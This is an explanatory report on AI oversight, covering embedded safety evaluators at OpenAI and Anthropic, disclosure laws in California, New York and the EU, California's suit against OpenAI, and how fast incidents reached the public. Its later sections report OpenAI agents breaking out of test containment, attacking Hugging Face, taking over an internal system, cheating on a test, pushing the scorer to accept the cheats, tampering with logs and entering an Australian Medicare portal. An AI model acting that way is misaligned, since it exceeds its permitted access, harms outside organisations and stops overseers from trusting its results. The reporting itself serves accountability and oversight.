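On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo published, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's. The table compares the Apollo and Transluce agreements with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

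| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; monitoring records | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning; selected alignment tests |
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks |
| Funding | None from Anthropic, which provides laptops and office space | – | None from OpenAI, which covers computing power, equipment and office space |
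| Control of conclusions | METR | Apollo; OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce |
| What the company can redact | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
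| Staff interviews | Staff can share most information, as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Can the evaluator disclose what the company withheld? | Yes, and whether it thinks the cuts were justified | Yes, and how the cuts affect its conclusions | Yes, including requests for access that OpenAI refused |

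The entry on METR's funding is based on Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the developer and take no money from it. Accenture would not meet that standard because Anthropic pays it.

The two agreements missing from the table are vaguer. Goodfire will study OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire is still providing OpenAI with a service as well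 as reviewing its models.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote where OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the company's monitors.

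#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce, one of the assessors OpenAI chose, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI's policy does, however, let employees give AI models access to those messages.

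OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She has a point, since six weeks is a sensible length for a trial, and Transluce expects to do a broader assessment in early 2027. The November agreements also improved the terms by letting Apollo and Transluce say what OpenAI withheld, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot. But OpenAI hasn't given anyone the access that Altman promised.

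Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its own promise, but it has given employee-level access to only six people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in much bigger teams. His objection is fair if the six must read everything. They may do better to investigate a few questions in depth, because employee-level access lets them look beyond a selected set of documents.

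### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected some of its researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The company's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

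Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies this and calls the stated reason a pretext. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

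OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI has not said publicly what else it found. It may have good legal reasons for this, and a fair employer doesn't publish everything it knows about people it dismisses.

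Outsiders can't settle the dispute. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people who work on sensitive subjects use them out of habit. The three had been unusually outspoken, which gives OpenAI a possible motive for dismissing them, but they may also have broken rules.

One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but six weeks later the company announced a new agreement with METR.

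Whoever is right, the dismissals affect other employees, because OpenAI hasn't said what was allowed and a researcher who talks to an evaluator can't be sure of staying within the rules. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-regulation.

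Apollo's agreement could make this worse. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern about the company therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing they had made contact. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, but this helps only if the assessor already knows whom to ask for.

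The rule about formal confirmation is easier to defend. Employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and a company should be able to correct a false claim before the public reads it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a modest and widely useful request from the researchers' letter, that OpenAI "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI's November announcement has a section on discussions with employees. To reassure its staff, the company would also need to promise that nobody will face retaliation for speaking honestly with an approved evaluator, and let someone outside management investigate complaints.

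### Who should control redactions?

METR's largest report so far shows why this is hard. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff used internal data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The project began before the embedded programme and had looser redaction rules. Anthropic could cut any non-public information, but METR could say that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

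METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that people would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, because the evidence had several plausible readings and even the researchers who saw it were unsure how to combine it.

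Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive. He said it would also give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

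This argument is better than an appeal to trade secrets because it would hold even for someone who didn't care about Anthropic's profits. Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. If evaluators could publish whatever they liked, many companies would also let in fewer of them or show them less.

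The information most valuable to a competitor is often also the most important for safety. Anthropic's October terms allow it to redact some details of model architecture. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were worried that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand and control. An evaluator who found such a problem might be able to say that a model was becoming harder to monitor but not why, so other scientists could not check the claim or help fix the problem.

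A company's control over access can also influence what evaluators write, apart from any redactions. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions took into account the risk that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They deserve credit for admitting this, and readers should assume that other evaluators feel the same pressure even if they don't mention it.

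Companies should have a narrow power to redact what evaluators publish. A right to cut "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since evaluators are embedded to learn what isn't public. It is much better to limit redactions to a short list of categories, as METR's October agreement does. Evaluators should also be free to say that a redaction removed something important, as METR, Apollo and Transluce now can.

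Someone independent of both sides should also read the full version. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can ask executives difficult questions but belongs to the organisation under review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should receive unredacted reports in some cases. A regulator could confirm that the cuts fit the agreed categories without revealing what was cut.

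### What a risk review can and cannot settle

Outside evaluators have already told the public things that companies had not. METR and Redwood revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack, though they had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and didn't get a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers.

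In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic had said in its September system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both statements could be true. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made development only 1.6 times as fast. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. People who read only the system card would have had little reason to suspect this.

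None of these reports certifies that a model is safe. Evaluators have no agreed safety standard for frontier models, as electrical inspectors do for kettles, so they answer narrower questions. METR's test of Opus 5.5, for example, left out alignment. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, including whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether the models have tried to do so during internal use. Even if Apollo finds no problem with these claims, the models could still help a criminal or give a patient dangerous advice.

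OpenAI has asked its four assessors to study models, training and safeguards, not executives' motives for choosing a launch date or whether they overruled anyone. An embedded evaluator might still come across a message in which a manager worries about a competitor's launch. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the message as confidential. Apollo could publish an employee's account of the launch decision only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. The public is more likely to see such a message in a lawsuit, where a judge can order the company to hand it over.

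## What must companies disclose by law?

Evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but several governments now require developers to publish or report certain facts. These laws mostly cover the same few companies. They differ in how much developers must disclose and who can read it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Even if a start-up with no revenue trained the world's most powerful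 model, it would therefore have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the company chooses the thresholds, and it can weaken them as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

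A company can also make promises outside the framework that California's SB 53 requires. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California can fine the company for failing to follow the compliance framework, but a broken promise in the voluntary policy violates SB 53 only if it amounts to a misleading statement.

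A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to publish the evaluators' conclusions. A system card counts as the report if it includes the required information, so a large developer could no longer legally publish its first card six weeks after release, as xAI did with Grok 4.

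The law also defines frontier models by an amount of computing, so a developer can't decide for itself which models count, the way OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders will have trouble checking that amount because most developers keep it secret.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as a chatbot contributing to a hundred suicides one at a time.

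Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain any of these reports under California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

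SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so the state has something to check if it later suspects that a company hid bad results.

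The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

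The list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. This part of SB 53 might therefore not protect the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, even if their conversations with outside groups were the real reason. Other California laws may still protect them.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation of the disclosure rules, but only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 16 minutes of its revenue. Companies probably fear the publicity and document demands that come with a lawsuit more than the fine.

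### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It also requires a published framework and a report at release. But developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

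Neither law requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, but even a very modest arrangement could comply. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own framework, which someone reading only the published documents would be unlikely to discover.

California's auditing legislation of 2026 deals with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, its two main bills would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct (AB 1405), and let the state designate private organisations to certify models as safe (SB 813).

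### The EU gives the details to officials

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Any developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also prepare technical documentation that covers some of the subjects that companies most often leave out of their public reports, including training methods, computing power and energy use. But it has to give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, only when the office asks for it. Business customers who build products on the model get a different set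 of documents.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Developers that sign the safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. In some cases they can deliver an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the developer describes its tests and their results, includes available reports from outside evaluators, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state what would invalidate that judgement, which developers seldom do in system cards.

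**Companies send the detailed Model Report to the regulator, not to the public.** They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The EU therefore collects much more detail than California, but Europeans may see very little of it.

As with evaluators' confidential findings, this keeps details of weak safeguards away from attackers but stops independent scientists from checking the conclusions. Officials can at least ask the company follow-up questions.

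The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### A release in California and the EU

Suppose a large developer releases a new model to Californians and Europeans on 10 December 2026. The company trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations and has signed the EU code. This table shows who can read the main documents.

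| Document | Law or code | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Everyone, possibly with redactions |
| Transparency report, often a system card | SB 53 | Everyone, possibly with redactions |
| Summary of training content | EU AI Act | Everyone |
| Summary of the Model Report | EU code | Everyone, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Full Model Report | EU code | The AI Office |
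| Technical documentation | EU AI Act | The AI Office, on request |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident reports | SB 53, EU AI Act | Officials; California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

On the day of release, a citizen could find out what the model is for, which restrictions apply, what the company concluded about catastrophic risk, and roughly what kinds of data it used for training. The documents are online, so people can read both the report that California requires and the EU training summary wherever they live.

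Suppose an outside evaluator disagreed with the company about whether the model could help make a biological weapon. SB 53 would require the company to disclose that the evaluator took part, but not that it disagreed. The AI Office would probably learn of the disagreement from the Model Report. California's officials would not automatically get that report, though they might have a summary of the risks from the model's internal use.

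If the company had kept the model for internal use, SB 53 would not have required a transparency report. The public might not know that the model existed, while the Office of Emergency Services could be receiving information about its risks every three months. Giving the model to selected customers would normally count as a release under the law, but giving it to an evaluator mainly for testing would not.

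### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of experimental models, including the July attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that it created a public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a whole community. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties.

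Both laws are much older and broader than SB 53. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had not designed the test to bring out that behaviour. The state can avoid arguing over whether the attack qualifies by claiming instead that OpenAI misled people about its safety and endangered them.

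The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications. If a court found that OpenAI had made a million misleading communications to consumers, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

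International Business Times UK explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could give the impression that OpenAI's agents had carried out 80 similar attacks. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI says none of the other incidents was as severe. The state points to an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

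Much of California's suit against OpenAI is about disclosure. The complaint refers to the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

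OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, strengthened its safeguards, and briefed the attorney general's office several times.

OpenAI may well have published more about this incident than most companies would and still have failed to answer the state's questions. A subpoena lets an investigator choose the subject, rather than leaving that choice to the company as a voluntary report does. Pusateri's point about other developers is relevant to which precautions were reasonable, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September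 that his office was also examining Anthropic.

No court had ruled on California's claims as of 17 November. The public may learn most before a verdict, during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face.

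The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting an industry-wide investigation, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually keeps them confidential during an investigation, which Myrow notes can take years.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. It can also send them formal requests for information, which don't accuse them of breaking the law. A company that gives false or misleading information risks a fine, so its reply deserves more trust than a press release, though the public normally can't read the reply.

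### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a self-described "statement of principles" and commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

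The accord is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it and no right for the public to read what the auditors find. If a company told customers it was following the accord when it wasn't, the FTC or a state could still sue it for deception. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise as vague as "robust internal controls."

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal law in Congress, after Politico obtained a copy. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review the companies regularly and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers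 could pay the evaluators directly as long as payment didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

The draft would also pre-empt, or override, state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but said it preferred federal rules. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law.

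Critics say this draft isn't strong enough to justify the exchange. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that it is weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal and, on matters such as internal use and reporting deadlines, weaker than some state laws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks passing the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are now. Mowshowitz collects these and other objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

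Calvin's main complaint is about the power to stop a dangerous model. To use it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe on the scale defined in SB 53 was imminent and that no milder measure would prevent it. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A clause in the draft also seems meant to stop states from halting models themselves, but a drafting error leaves it without effect. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that one reluctant official couldn't block action.

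Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, views Anthropic's draft bill more favorably. He calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers have proposed, and he likes its rules on auditors' access to information. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Anthropic's draft has no licensing, and Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering developers cheap, undemanding audits.

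David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, criticized the draft from the other side, saying it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says the company will rewrite the section on state laws to make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also says Anthropic is considering how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defends court approval as a protection against abuse of a substantial power, and says the draft takes its damage thresholds from California law.

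The fear of abuse is reasonable after the June order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, and Wiblin, despite his objections, understands why the company doesn't want to give a hostile administration more discretion. But that fear is a better reason to require a judge's approval than to override state laws. If Anthropic worries that federal officials will misuse their power or refuse to use it, it has a reason to want states to keep some power of their own.

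The bill would improve on SB 53 in at least one way. Cimino says it requires companies to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. That rule would clearly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whether or not the attack raised the risk of a catastrophe. Congress could adopt the rule as a national minimum and let states demand more.

### The reason for a release

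These laws require companies to disclose risks and safeguards, but rarely their reasons for releasing a model. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, and large developers to explain how they review risks before deployment. A developer could comply fully without saying why it chose that month, how much it expected to earn, which staff objected, or whether it rushed the launch to beat a competitor.

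The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their motives for releasing a model. In its Model Report, a developer must describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. This might reveal who made the decision and what they considered. But the developer can still explain only why it found the risk acceptable, and it has to give the full answer only to the AI Office.

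Lawsuits address motive more directly. In a suit filed in June, Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman put "speed to market and commercial gain" ahead of users' safety, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Bonta similarly blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development". But California doesn't have to prove a motive to win either of its claims, so a judge could rule for the state without deciding why OpenAI acted as it did.

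## How soon does the public hear when something goes wrong?

California and the EU set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials, but neither sets one for telling the public. In 2026 the public waited from a few days to 11 months to hear about incidents.

The delay before the public hears has two parts. Detection delay runs from the event until the company realises what happened. Disclosure delay runs from then until the company tells the people affected, or everyone. A company has to monitor its models better to shorten the detection delay, but it can shorten the disclosure delay just by speaking sooner.

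| Incident | Event | Company knew | Those affected told | Public learned | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (warning signs from May) | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
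| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini test | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |
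| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the event | Meta |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

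According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

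Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* criticises the delay, though by OpenAI's dates the company told Hugging Face nine days after the breach began. The breach went undetected for the first eight days. After OpenAI received the alert, it told Hugging Face within about a day and the public a day later.

But some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, another alert led responders to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took an internal system offline because agents had gained control of it. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

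OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This makes it hard to say when the company "knew". One team knew in May that agents were getting out, responders knew by early July that agents had taken over an internal system, and nobody connected any of it to an attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. A company can truthfully give the last date as the time it knew, and so appear to have acted quickly.

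The public learned all this in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, the company added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. It first described the agents' message board on 5 August, at a security conference. It disclosed the missed warnings on 26 August, in its technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

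That was three months after the first team noticed the problem. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because investigators had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents had done. But OpenAI could still have said in July that its staff had seen agents escape before, even if it couldn't yet explain how the events were related.

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research also changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. In July, OpenAI had described them as fixed on obtaining the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

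OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings of May and June and the company's response after the attack fell outside that week, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of both.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI discovered the incident only because it began reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face attack. It had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails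 and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

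The public waited 97 days to hear about the breach. OpenAI took 54 of them to identify it and another 29 to tell Australia. Officials spent the remaining 14 checking the report, briefing ministers and preparing the announcement.

Australia bears some responsibility for those last two weeks, because one official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. But the government was also waiting for OpenAI, and wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

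Some of what Australians first heard was wrong. Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, a month after it actually did. He also assumed that the agent had been looking into medicine spending for commercial reasons. OpenAI later explained that it had been training the model on research questions, and that the agent had been working on one about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria.

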